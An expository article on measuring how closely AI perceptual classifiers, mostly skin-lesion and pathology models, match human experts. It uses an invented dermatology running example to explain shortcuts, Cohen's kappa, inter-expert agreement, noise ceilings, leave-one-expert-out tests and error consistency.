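# Measuring how well AI classifiers match human experts in perceptual tasks

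## What is being compared when a model is set beside an expert?

Perceptual classification means assigning an image, a sound or a signal to a category by inspecting it. A radiologist does this when naming a finding on a chest X-ray, and a dermatologist when deciding whether a dark spot is a melanoma, an aggressive skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Neural networks now perform many of the same tasks, and their developers mostly judge them by accuracy, the share of cases they label correctly. But a model and an expert can be equally accurate and still make mistakes on different patients, rely on different parts of an image and be unsure about different cases. Researchers who study these differences use "alignment" to mean how closely a model's errors, representations, explanations or uncertainty match those of human experts. This is narrower than the term's usual meaning in AI safety, which concerns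 the goals of AI systems.

As a running example, suppose we have 200 photographs of skin lesions taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that makes structures below the skin's surface visible. Biopsies later showed that 60 of the lesions were melanomas and 140 were moles. Five dermatologists and one model label each photograph "melanoma" or "mole". The numbers are invented, but real studies have much the same design.

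### What each side can supply

The label is the easiest output to get from a model. The model produces it by applying a threshold, chosen by the developer, to class probabilities, say 0.83 for melanoma and 0.17 for mole. It computes those probabilities from its representation, the list of numbers that encodes the image inside the network. Extra software can produce a heat map marking the parts of the image said to have influenced the output. Some models also give reasons in words, as free text or as ticks against a list of clinical features.

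Like a classifier, a dermatologist gives a label and can attach a confidence to it. Researchers can't read a dermatologist's internal representation of an image as a list of numbers, so they study it indirectly by asking which lesions look alike. The closest equivalent to a heat map is a record of where the dermatologist looked, as in the eye-tracking study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), or a region the dermatologist draws on the image. Dermatologists can also write down their reasons. They spend longer on some images than others, whereas a conventional image classifier does the same amount of computation for every image.

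Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, collected most of these records in one project. Their 116 clinicians diagnosed melanomas and moles, picked their reasons from a fixed list of features such as "grey patterns", marked where each feature appeared on the lesion, and rated their confidence and their trust in the model. The model's output used the same list, so the researchers could compare the clinicians' reasons with the model's item by item.

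Comparisons between a model and an expert differ in how directly they examine internal processing. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes comparisons of internal representations, of confidences, of answers to single cases, and of error patterns over whole classes. Internal data are expensive to get from people, since they may require brain scans. Answers are easier to collect, but it is still unclear how strongly similar answers indicate similar processing.

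### Equal accuracy, different evidence

Suppose the model and one of the five dermatologists each get 170 of the 200 images right. They might both get the same 30 images wrong, or each might miss a different 30. Their accuracy would be the same either way, but comparing which images each got right would reveal the difference. Even if their errors matched perfectly, that would not show which features of the photographs their answers depended on.

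A network can classify skin photographs using cues other than the skin itself. Clinicians outline suspicious areas in ink and place rulers beside lesions to show their size. If they do this more often for lesions that turn out to be melanomas, the ink and rulers predict the label, and a network that detects them will score well on test images from the same clinics. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut.

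*Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) isolated the effect of surgical ink on a classifier approved for medical use in Europe. Researchers photographed 130 lesions (107 moles and 23 melanomas), first on clean skin and then with violet surgical ink beside them, and ran both sets through the classifier. Its specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it labelled harmless, fell from 84.1 per cent on clean skin to 45.8 per cent with ink. False alarms on the same 107 moles rose from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped out the ink, specificity rose to 97.2 per cent, higher than on clean skin, so something about the surroundings or the framing seems to have affected the scores even without ink. The researchers suspected that ink had been common in the melanoma images used for training.

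Such cues are still in the data. Wegley, Hoog and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy*, examined the 25,331 images of ISIC 2019, a public collection used to train many skin classifiers, and found ruler marks in 3,445, ink in 621 and dark borders from the lens in 9,187. A cue can be present without being useful, but *CAMEO* (2026) cites earlier work by Bissoto and colleagues in which classifiers stayed accurate after the researchers had removed the lesion from the image, which no dermatologist could do.

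In a milder case, Chanda and colleagues compared two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy. One was trained on diagnoses alone and reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the scores on melanomas and on moles) of 80 per cent. The other was also trained on dermatologists' annotations and reached 81 per cent. The researchers divided the average heat-map intensity inside the lesion by the average outside it, which gave a ratio of 4.1 for the first classifier and 35.9 for the second. The exact ratios deserve some caution because heat maps have faults of their own. In *CAMEO*, for instance, the heat maps place a bright patch on a ruler, which the paper attributes to the mapping method's strong response to sharp edges.

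Most classifiers probably use a mix of valid and invalid cues. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five skin-lesion classifiers, two of them smartphone apps, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). For each classifier, they trained a generative model to redraw a lesion in two versions, one that the classifier scored as benign and one as malignant. Two dermatologists, who did not know which version was which, noted how they differed. Over thousands of pairs, the most frequent difference was darker pigment in the lesion, which dermatologists also treat as a warning sign. But the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph also affected the scores.

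Melanoma scores also rose with pigmentation in all 21 of the newer classifiers that Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained on two large image collections for *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. They used generated images to increase pigmentation step by step, but this also altered other features of the lesion, so pigmentation alone may not explain the rise.

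### When the model is right and the experts are wrong

Not every departure from the panel is a defect. *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* (Heinlein, Maron and colleagues, 2024) compared a classifier with dermatologists in patient care. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis*, the classifier caught 92.1 per cent of the melanomas and the dermatologists 73.4 per cent, but its specificity was lower, at 67.3 per cent against 82.8 per cent. At those rates, the model in the running example would catch 55 of the 60 melanomas and raise 46 false alarms, while the dermatologists would catch 44 and raise 24. Part of that gap may only reflect where the developers set the threshold. Still, scoring the model by its agreement with the dermatologists would have penalised it for the extra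 melanomas it caught.

Other comparisons favour the model more clearly. In the reader study of *DermINO* (2025), a skin-image model scored 96.25 per cent on one image set, while 23 dermatology readers averaged 69.89 per cent with only 20 seconds per image. In *Artificial intelligence-based classification of Spitz tumors*, a model separated Spitz tumours, growths that resemble melanoma under the microscope, from conventional melanomas with an accuracy of 0.89. Four experienced pathologists averaged 0.77, but the gap was statistically significant for only one of them. But *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026) pooled 11 studies that followed patients forward in time and found models and dermatologists roughly level, though the evidence had a high risk of bias.

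A disagreement between a model and an expert needs checking before anyone calls it an error, and a correct answer may need checking too. If a model overrules dermatologists and is right because it relied on ink marks on the skin, it will make mistakes at a clinic that doesn't mark the skin.

### The label and the panel are separate yardsticks

Judging a model right and the experts wrong requires a reference label, the answer that a study counts as correct. This label may come from an independent test, a consensus among experts, or a majority vote. In all 11 studies that Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues pooled, the label for suspected melanomas came from microscopic examination of the removed tissue. For benign lesions, some studies also used tissue, some followed the patient over time, and some relied on expert consensus.

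When the reference label is the experts' own majority vote, agreeing with the label is nearly the same as agreeing with the experts, and a model can never be scored as more accurate than the majority. A model can match the label while disagreeing with the experts if the label comes from a tissue test instead. Even that test is not entirely independent of expert judgment, because a pathologist reads the slide by eye, and the publications for nine of the 11 studies left unclear whether the pathologists already knew the dermatologists' diagnosis.

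*An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens* shows that a case's original label can differ from the majority opinion of experts. Six dermatopathologists, specialists in skin tissue, reread 73 cases and decided whether each was a squamous cell carcinoma or a common wart. All six agreed on 43 cases. In four cases, most of the specialists chose wart where the original label was carcinoma, so a model can match either the label or the majority on those cases, but not both.

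### Cohen's kappa

Either kind of agreement needs a number, and the plain percentage misleads when one answer is much more common than the other. Two dermatologists who call nearly everything a mole will agree most of the time even if neither looks at the pictures. Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two judges after subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of images on which the two judges agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each used the categories at the same rates but answered independently. pₑ is calculated by multiplying the two judges' rates for each category and adding up the products. Xu and colleagues give the same rule for any number of categories. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

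Two of the five dermatologists in the running example might answer like this:

| | B: melanoma | B: mole | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: melanoma | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| A: mole | 10 | 130 | 140 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The two readers agree on 40 + 130 = 170 of the 200 images, so the observed agreement, pₒ, is 0.85. Reader A says "melanoma" 30 per cent of the time and reader B 25 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.60. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625.

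Now suppose that each reader calls only 10 of the 200 lesions melanoma, and that they have two of those lesions in common. They agree on 184 lesions, or 92 per cent, which is higher than before, but chance alone would give 90.5 per cent, so kappa drops to about 0.16.

The formula for kappa doesn't take into account whether either judge is correct. Two readers with the same misconception will get a high kappa, and swapping A and B doesn't change the result. The second judge can be another dermatologist, the model or the reference label, and the meaning of kappa depends on which one is used.

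In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) used kappa to measure how well dermatologists' diagnoses matched the label. They gave six dermatologists 270 images from eight diagnostic classes. The study's neural networks had all classified 80 of these images correctly and the other 190 incorrectly. The dermatologists matched the label 66.2 per cent of the time on the first group, with a kappa of 0.61, and 29.6 per cent of the time on the second, with a kappa of 0.08. The second kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 23 per cent agreement, rather than the 12.5 per cent expected if guesses were spread evenly across eight classes, because both labels and diagnoses are concentrated in a few classes, especially melanoma.

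On those 190 images, the dermatologists' agreement with one another was 0.275, measured by a version of kappa for several readers. That is low, but higher than their agreement with the labels, which was 0.08. The two figures come from different formulas and are not exactly comparable, but the dermatologists seem to have shared some view of these lesions that the labels contradict. Faulty labels are an unlikely explanation, because tissue examination had confirmed 245 of the 254 hard images whose label source Cino and colleagues could trace. Some of the photographs were blurred, and others may show lesions that look like a different condition. A model that matched these experts perfectly would get most of the images wrong. Any comparison between a model and experts is limited by how far the experts agree with one another.

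### What the measures are for, and who the humans are

The ink experiment suggests that the most practical use of such measures is to find shortcuts before a classifier is used on patients. The next is to predict where a classifier will fail, which DeGrave and colleagues argue is easier when we know what it relies on. The causes of failures matter as much as their number. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024), a university account of the same audit, distinguishes false alarms over heavily pigmented moles, which a cautious dermatologist would probably also have sent for biopsy, from errors caused by hair or the pinkness of the surrounding skin.

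The third use is oversight. The clinician is responsible for the diagnosis, as Chanda and colleagues point out, and can hardly check a machine's suggestion without knowing which features of the lesion it is based on.

Not all of these aims require models to resemble people more closely. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared human annotators with 13 models on small photographs of ten everyday categories, such as cats, ships and trucks. Every model was more accurate than the people, with scores of 84.5 to 90.0 per cent against roughly 82. The models tended to repeat one another's mistakes, while the people made different ones and did better than the models on images where the models' confidence was low. A simple scheme that combined people and models did better than either alone because their mistakes differed, so adding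 a model that made exactly the same mistakes as people would not have helped.

The people in that study had no special training in the task, and much of the evidence on alignment comes from lay observers like them. Xu and colleagues also tested their measures on everyday images and on videos of ordinary activities. Lay observers are cheaper and easier to find than dermatologists. Cino and colleagues attribute the small size of their panel partly to the work involved, since each member had to read 270 images.

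Results from one group may not carry over to the other. Almost any adult can say whether a clear photograph shows a cat, and if everyone says it does, there is little reason to doubt them. Whether a lesion is a melanoma depends on tissue that the photograph does not show, so a whole panel can agree and still be wrong. Experts have also learned what to look for, though some have much more experience than others. The dermatologists in the study by Cino and colleagues each had more than 20 years of experience, while the specialists who read images for *DermINO* averaged three.

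## How far do experts agree with one another?

Every score for how well a model agrees with experts needs to be compared with how well the experts agree with one another, which researchers can only measure by having several experts read the same cases independently. Suppose a model and a pathologist agree with a kappa of 0.45 on a set of skin biopsies. If two pathologists agree with a kappa of 0.8 on the same slides, the model agrees with the pathologist much less than a colleague would, but if their kappa is 0.42, it agrees about as well as a colleague would.

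### Agreement on breast and skin biopsies

*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) studied 115 practising pathologists in eight US states. Each read 60 slides from a pool of 240 and sorted them into four categories: benign, atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of later cancer), ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts) and invasive cancer. Three internationally known specialists had set the reference labels by reading every slide independently and then discussing the cases they disagreed on.

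The participants matched the reference label in 75.3 per cent of 6,900 readings. The rate was 96 per cent for invasive cancer, 87 per cent for benign tissue, 84 per cent for carcinoma in situ and only 48 per cent for atypia. The specialists also disagreed on some cases. Before their discussions, all three agreed on 180 of the 240 cases. In cases finally labelled atypia, their individual readings matched that label 80 per cent of the time, even though they had helped to set it.

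Experts also disagree with themselves. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists reread breast biopsies they had diagnosed six months before. They repeated their diagnosis for 92 per cent of invasive cancers and 84 per cent of carcinomas in situ, but for only 53 per cent of cases with atypia.

*Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) measured both kinds of agreement on the same slides. The researchers had 187 pathologists read skin biopsies and grouped their diagnoses into five classes of increasing severity. At least eight months later, 118 of the pathologists read the same slides again without being told they had seen them before. The table gives the percentage of second opinions that fell in the same class as the first.

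| First diagnosis | Same pathologist, months later | Different pathologist |
|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | 77 | 71 |
| II: moderately abnormal mole | 35 | 25 |
| III: severely abnormal mole or melanoma in situ | 60 | 45 |
| IV: early invasive melanoma | 63 | 46 |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 83 | 77 |
| All classes | 67 | 55 |
| Average kappa | 0.57 | 0.42 |

Elmore and colleagues had deliberately filled the set with difficult slides, whereas in ordinary practice about 83 per cent of these biopsies belong to class I. After reweighting their results to that mix, they estimated that a specialist panel would confirm 82.8 per cent of diagnoses. An agreement figure therefore applies only to cases like those it was measured on, and experts' agreement on hard slides is the wrong standard for a model tested on easy ones.

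In a more recent study, eight expert pathologists read slides of 792 suspected melanomas that German hospitals had collected consecutively, without picking out hard cases. Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, report that all eight chose the same category, out of four, in 53.5 per cent of cases, and at least five did so in 90.9 per cent. The group's kappa was 0.70 overall but only 0.43 for non-invasive melanoma, where all eight agreed on 10 of 73 cases. Most skin-image classifiers learn from labels based on tissue examinations, usually by fewer than eight pathologists.

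### Why experts disagree, and what a model should copy

Some images do not contain enough information to settle the answer. Pathologists can partly tell which ones. In the breast study by Elmore and colleagues, they matched the reference label in 81 per cent of the readings they rated easier and 62 per cent of those they rated harder. A model should reproduce this kind of disagreement by spreading its probability over the plausible answers rather than guessing at random.

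*Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (Khalin, Zaychenkova and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement among experts as a direct measure of how ambiguous an image is, and separates this from uncertainty due to the model's lack of knowledge. It trains models on soft labels, which record how the experts' votes were distributed. Disagreement is a reasonable measure of ambiguity if the experts are equally skilled and careful, but votes also differ for reasons that have little to do with the image.

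Experts disagree partly because they draw the line between categories in different places. The eight pathologists in the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues all read the same slides, but the share each called invasive melanoma ranged from 18.8 to 28.9 per cent, and the share each called non-invasive melanoma ranged from 4.7 to 18.6 per cent.

Fixed cut-offs make small differences between experts look large. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists estimated the percentage of cells in each of 199 lung tumours that carried PD-L1, a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. Their estimates differed by 8 percentage points on average. But the treatment categories have boundaries at 1 and 50 per cent, and all three pathologists chose the same category for only 62 per cent of the tumours. Developers have no reason to make a model copy any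 one expert's threshold. They should choose one by weighing missed cancers against false alarms, and can compare the model with experts on the underlying percentages before applying any cut-off.

Experts also differ in skill, and a model should not copy the weaker ones. Pathologists who saw fewer than five breast cases a week matched the specialists' reference label 72 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for those who saw at least 20. Elmore and colleagues caution, however, that there is no evidence that the specialists' labels predict patient outcomes better than the participants' diagnoses do. Some of this difference may reflect familiarity with the specialists' conventions rather than skill.

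Finally, experts have lapses, which a model should not reproduce. One of the invasive cancers in the breast set was mostly carcinoma in situ with a tiny invasive spot. Two of the three specialists missed the spot when they read the slide independently, but the panel confirmed it when they met.

Repeat readings help to separate these causes. Two pathologists with exactly the same training and thresholds would still disagree about as often as one pathologist disagrees with their own earlier reading. In the skin-biopsy study, pathologists disagreed with their own earlier readings 33 per cent of the time and with each other's 45 per cent of the time. So ambiguity and lapses probably account for most of the disagreement in that study, although a pathologist's thresholds could also have drifted over the eight months between readings.

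### The noise ceiling

If the experts' answers contain noise, even a perfect model can't match them completely. The noise ceiling is the highest score such a model could reach. It is easiest to derive for correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

Suppose ten dermatologists now rate how suspicious each of the 200 lesions in the running example looks, on a scale from 0 to 100, and we correlate the model's scores with the panel's average ratings. We can think of each average as a signal plus noise. The signal is the average rating that an infinitely large panel of similar dermatologists would give, and the noise is the error from asking only ten.

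1. Split the panel at random into two groups of five, average the ratings within each group, and correlate the two sets of averages. Say the result is 0.6. The groups share the signal but not the noise, so 60 per cent of the variance in a five-person average is signal and 40 per cent is noise.
2. Go back to the full panel. Averaging over twice as many people halves the variance of the noise and leaves the signal unchanged, so the signal's share rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This share is the panel's reliability. The general rule, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, is 2r / (1 + r), where r is the correlation between the halves.
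3. Take the square root. Two separate panels of ten would correlate at 0.75 because both contain noise. A perfect model would give the signal itself, with no noise on its side, so it would do better and reach √0.75 = 0.87. This is the ceiling.
4. Divide the model's score by the ceiling. A model that correlates with the panel at 0.52 has reached 0.52 / 0.87, or 60 per cent, of what is attainable.

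A single split may give too high or too low an estimate by chance, so researchers usually repeat the first step with many splits. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) gives the standard version, which applies the correction to each split, averages the results and then takes the square root.

Researchers also use the word "ceiling" for other quantities. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses the reliability as the upper limit, without taking its square root. In the example, that would lower the ceiling to 0.75 and raise the model's result from 60 to 69 per cent. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026) plots the uncorrected correlation between two halves of the human data, which would be 0.6 in the example. A model's percentage of the ceiling therefore means little unless we know which quantity the ceiling is.

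The model can be noisy as well, since training the same network twice gives slightly different scores. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026), which used ratings of images, accounts for this by multiplying the human reliability by the average correlation between versions of the model before taking the square root. If the versions correlated at 0.9, the ceiling in the example would fall from 0.87 to 0.82.

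Like kappa, this calculation does not measure whether the experts are right. A misconception shared by all ten dermatologists counts as signal, and a model that avoids it will score below the ceiling.

### How many experts are enough?

By the same reasoning, if a single expert's ratings have reliability r₁, the average of n experts' ratings has reliability n·r₁ / (1 + (n − 1)·r₁). *SCRIBE* (2026) uses this formula for human ratings. In the example, r₁ is 0.23. The last column below shows how the same model would score against panels of different sizes.

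| Dermatologists on the panel | Reliability | Ceiling | Model's expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.56 |

The model's score nearly doubles from the first row to the last, though the model is the same. Raw correlations from studies with different panel sizes are therefore hard to compare. Lay ratings can be even noisier. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people judged how safe streets looked in photographs, and a single rating had a reliability of only 0.138.

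Panels need to be larger if the aim is to learn which cases divide opinion. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) trained language models on a dataset in which 100 people had judged how each pair of sentences was related. With about ten people per pair, the models gained most of the available improvement in matching the overall spread of answers, but they needed between 20 and 50 to learn which pairs people disagreed about. These people were not experts looking at images, and the numbers may well differ for dermatologists, but panels of three to eight specialists look small for identifying the cases that divide opinion.

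### Leaving one expert out

The noise ceiling measures a model against a perfect one, but often we only want to know whether the model agrees with the panel as well as one of its own members does. Comparing each member with the full panel would be unfair to the model, because the panel's answers include the member's own. The three breast specialists, for example, matched their consensus labels 90.3 per cent of the time, against 75.3 per cent for the participants, and some of that advantage must come from having set the labels themselves.

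The leave-one-expert-out comparison removes this advantage. We set aside dermatologist A and measure how well A and the model each agree with the other four. We then do the same for each of the other dermatologists in turn.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test of when a large language model can replace human annotators. The test applies to any classifier. Suppose that three of the four dermatologists other than A call a lesion a melanoma and the fourth calls it a mole. If the model says "melanoma" and A says "mole", the model agrees with 75 per cent of the others and A with 25 per cent, so the model does better on that image.

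Suppose the model does better on 20 of the 200 images, A does better on 40, and they tie on the other 140. Ties count for both sides, so the model is at least as good as A on 80 per cent of the images, and A is at least as good as the model on 90 per cent. The researchers then test whether this gap of 10 percentage points is reliably smaller than a margin they chose beforehand. They repeat this for each member of the panel, correct for the number of tests, and accept the model if it passes against at least half of them.

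Calderon and colleagues use a margin of 0.2 when the people are experts, because expert time is expensive. With that margin, the model in the example passes against A, even though A beat the model twice as often as the model beat A. A margin this wide may make sense for labelling a large dataset cheaply, but it is hard to defend for diagnosis. The test also favours conformity. Calderon and colleagues prove that always giving the majority answer earns the best possible score, even if the majority is sometimes wrong.

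They tried the test on skin lesions, among other material. Six annotators, whom they class as skilled rather than expert, had scored images of lesions on five melanoma-related features. Each feature of each image counted as one item, for 500 items in all. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, passed against all six annotators, and OpenAI's GPT-4o passed against none. Their correlations with the human scores were fairly close, though, at 0.73 and 0.67. The models did well on colour and poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders.

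The 2025 test needs the same people to label every image, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. The test repeatedly draws three human answers per item, swaps one for the model's, and checks whether agreement among the three falls. A model can still pass if disagreement rises by up to 10 per cent. Across 20 datasets with mostly lay annotators, newer models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations.

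One of those datasets, a set of small everyday photographs, had independent labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's verdicts against them. Of the nine setups (a model with a particular style of prompt) that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate setups did. The test is unreliable when people barely agree, because a model that answers at random can pass. Omar and colleagues advise using it only where human agreement, on a scale similar to kappa, is at least 0.2.

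### Who sits on the panel, and do they confer?

Experts who discuss a case can correct one another's lapses, as the breast specialists did with the invasive spot. But a single consensus label per case doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, so it can't be used to calculate a noise ceiling or to repeat the analysis with one expert left out. The breast study has both consensus and individual diagnoses, because the specialists recorded their own before they met.

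The choice of experts matters most for borderline cases. Elmore and colleagues scored their skin pathologists against three different reference labels: the consensus of three specialists, the most common diagnosis among participants with specialist training, and the most common among all participants. The results varied with the label, but more than 40 per cent of readings in classes II to IV disagreed with whichever label was used. In the breast study, the specialists' consensus differed from the participants' most common diagnosis in 17 disputed cases, and using the participants' diagnosis for those cases barely changed the overall result.

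Experts on a panel can also fall into groups that disagree about the right answer. Omar and colleagues simulated annotators from two such groups. A model that followed the larger group usually passed their test, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated. A model trained in one tradition of pathology could fail in the same way against a panel drawn mostly from another.

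Even the rule for settling split votes can affect a dataset's labels. In the study by Haggenmüller and colleagues, no category won five of the eight votes in 72 cases, so the most experienced pathologist decided those alone. That pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than anyone else on the panel. Of the 199 lesions labeled as invasive melanoma, 37 were given that label by this pathologist's decision, so a model trained on these labels will partly learn that person's threshold for diagnosing invasive melanoma.

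## Do the model and the experts make the same mistakes?

Error consistency measures how strongly a model and an expert tend to fail on the same cases. It is Cohen's kappa applied to whether each judge was right or wrong on each case, rather than to their labels, so it requires a reference label for every case. Most of the evidence comes from lay observers looking at everyday photographs, though a few studies of radiologists, dermatologists and pathologists are also relevant.

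### From shared errors to a score

Suppose one dermatologist in the running example labels 180 of the 200 lesions correctly and the model labels 160 correctly.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist right | 152 | 28 | 180 |
| Dermatologist wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

If the two made their errors independently, the chance that both are right about a lesion would be p₁p₂, the product of their accuracies. The chance that both are wrong would be (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The expected agreement is the sum of the two:

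p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.74

The observed agreement is the share of lesions that both got right or both got wrong, (152 + 12) / 200 = 0.82. Kappa is (0.82 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.31. If the errors were independent, we would expect 4 shared mistakes, but there were 12.

*More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, in which kappa is twice the covariance between the two records of right and wrong answers, divided by one minus the expected agreement. The covariance is the share of lesions that both got right minus the share expected by chance, or 0.76 − 0.72 = 0.04. Kappa is then 2 × 0.04 / 0.26, which is again 0.31.

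Unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can go. The dermatologist made 20 errors and the model made 40, so even if the model had misclassified every lesion the dermatologist did, it would have made 20 errors that the dermatologist didn't. Observed agreement could then be at most 0.90, and kappa at most (0.90 − 0.74) / 0.26 = 0.62. The actual kappa is half of this maximum.

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, derive an upper limit on kappa of (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), where d is the difference in accuracy between the two judges. For a difference of 0.10 the limit is 0.80, but only judges who are right about half the time can reach it. The highest kappa possible for the same difference falls as the judges become more accurate. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*,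 prove that kappa is zero whenever one of the two judges makes no errors, however many the other makes.

### People against networks

*Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency as a way to compare people with neural networks. The data came from an earlier experiment in which ten lay observers saw each image for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 everyday categories, such as car, dog and chair. Normal photographs would have produced too few errors, so the images were line drawings, black silhouettes, and "cue-conflict" pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Sixteen convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, labelled the same images.

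On the cue-conflict pictures, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331. ResNet-50, a widely used network, averaged 0.068 with people, and AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, averaged 0.080. CORnet-S, whose designers modelled it on the primate visual system, scored 0.066 with people but 0.711 with ResNet-50. The highest score, 0.793, was between two networks from different design families, one with 121 layers and the other with 18. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks used much the same strategy, which was very different from people's.

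Part of that contrast came from the method of comparison. People were right about 75 per cent of the silhouettes and the networks about 54 per cent, which caps kappa at roughly 0.56 for an average pairing of a person with a network. Qian and colleagues reanalysed the line drawings and found that kappa was low where the gap in accuracy was large. They also found a fault in how the 2020 study obtained the networks' answers. The networks sorted images into 1,000 narrow categories, and the study averaged the probabilities of related categories to get the 16 broad ones. On line drawings this rule pushed the networks towards a few answers, and networks pushed towards the same answers will be right and wrong on many of the same images for that reason alone. When Qian and colleagues fitted a new classifier to each network's internal features, the networks agreed with one another much less.

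The finding that people agree with one another more than with networks has held up better. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models on photographs with six artificial distortions that are very rare on the web, such as rebuilding the picture from small unrelated photographs. Nineteen university students provided 11,400 answers for comparison. The best models matched or beat the best students, whereas a few years earlier people were far ahead. But error consistency between models and students still ranged from 0 to 0.4, as it had for older models. Li and colleagues infer that the models succeed by different means than people do. This seems plausible, though the best models were far more accurate than any student on three of the six distortions, which partly explains the low error consistency.

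### Blurring the images

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, raised error consistency without retraining a model. The previous best score on a standard set of distorted photographs belonged to Imagen, a Google image generator that earlier researchers had adapted for classification. Those researchers suspected that learning to generate images had made Imagen more human-like. Wolff and colleagues noticed that Imagen also shrinks every image to 64 × 64 pixels before classifying it, which removes fine detail. They tested OpenCLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, on shrunken images and on blurred ones. The human answers came from lay observers who had seen the sharp versions.

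| | Error consistency with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| OpenCLIP, sharp images | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.71 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.72 |

Blurring closed more than half the gap to the human score. It also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to exactly the human level, which by itself makes a higher kappa possible. But accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Imagen was about as accurate as people and scored only 0.31. Wolff and colleagues think people cannot pick up fine detail in a fifth of a second, so blurring gives the model roughly the information the observers had. The best amount of blur was close to the amount predicted from measurements of human contrast sensitivity at that viewing time.

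Doctors can look at an image for much longer, so the same blur won't necessarily make a medical classifier resemble them. *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* tested radiologists and networks on mammograms at eight levels of blur. For soft-tissue lesions, the networks' output depended on fine detail that made no difference to the radiologists. Some of that detail was coarse enough for radiologists to see, but they apparently did not use it.

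Wolff and colleagues calculated that the highest error consistency any model could reach on their set of images is 0.674, at an accuracy of 67 per cent. This is higher than the 0.43 between people because, as with the noise ceiling, a model can be free of the noise in each person's answers. The highest possible consistency falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100 per cent, so beyond a certain point a model can only become more accurate by becoming less like people on this measure.

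Some recent models no longer score low. *More Accurate, Less Human* tested models on Gestalt grouping, the tendency to see separate elements as one figure. The strongest recent models had an average kappa of 0.54 to 0.59 with ten human observers, higher than the average of 0.489 between pairs of observers. Some models still differed a good deal from people. SigLIP, an image-and-text model, was more accurate than the observers, but its right and wrong answers correlated at only 0.53 with the share of people who got each item right, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

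### How many images does it take?

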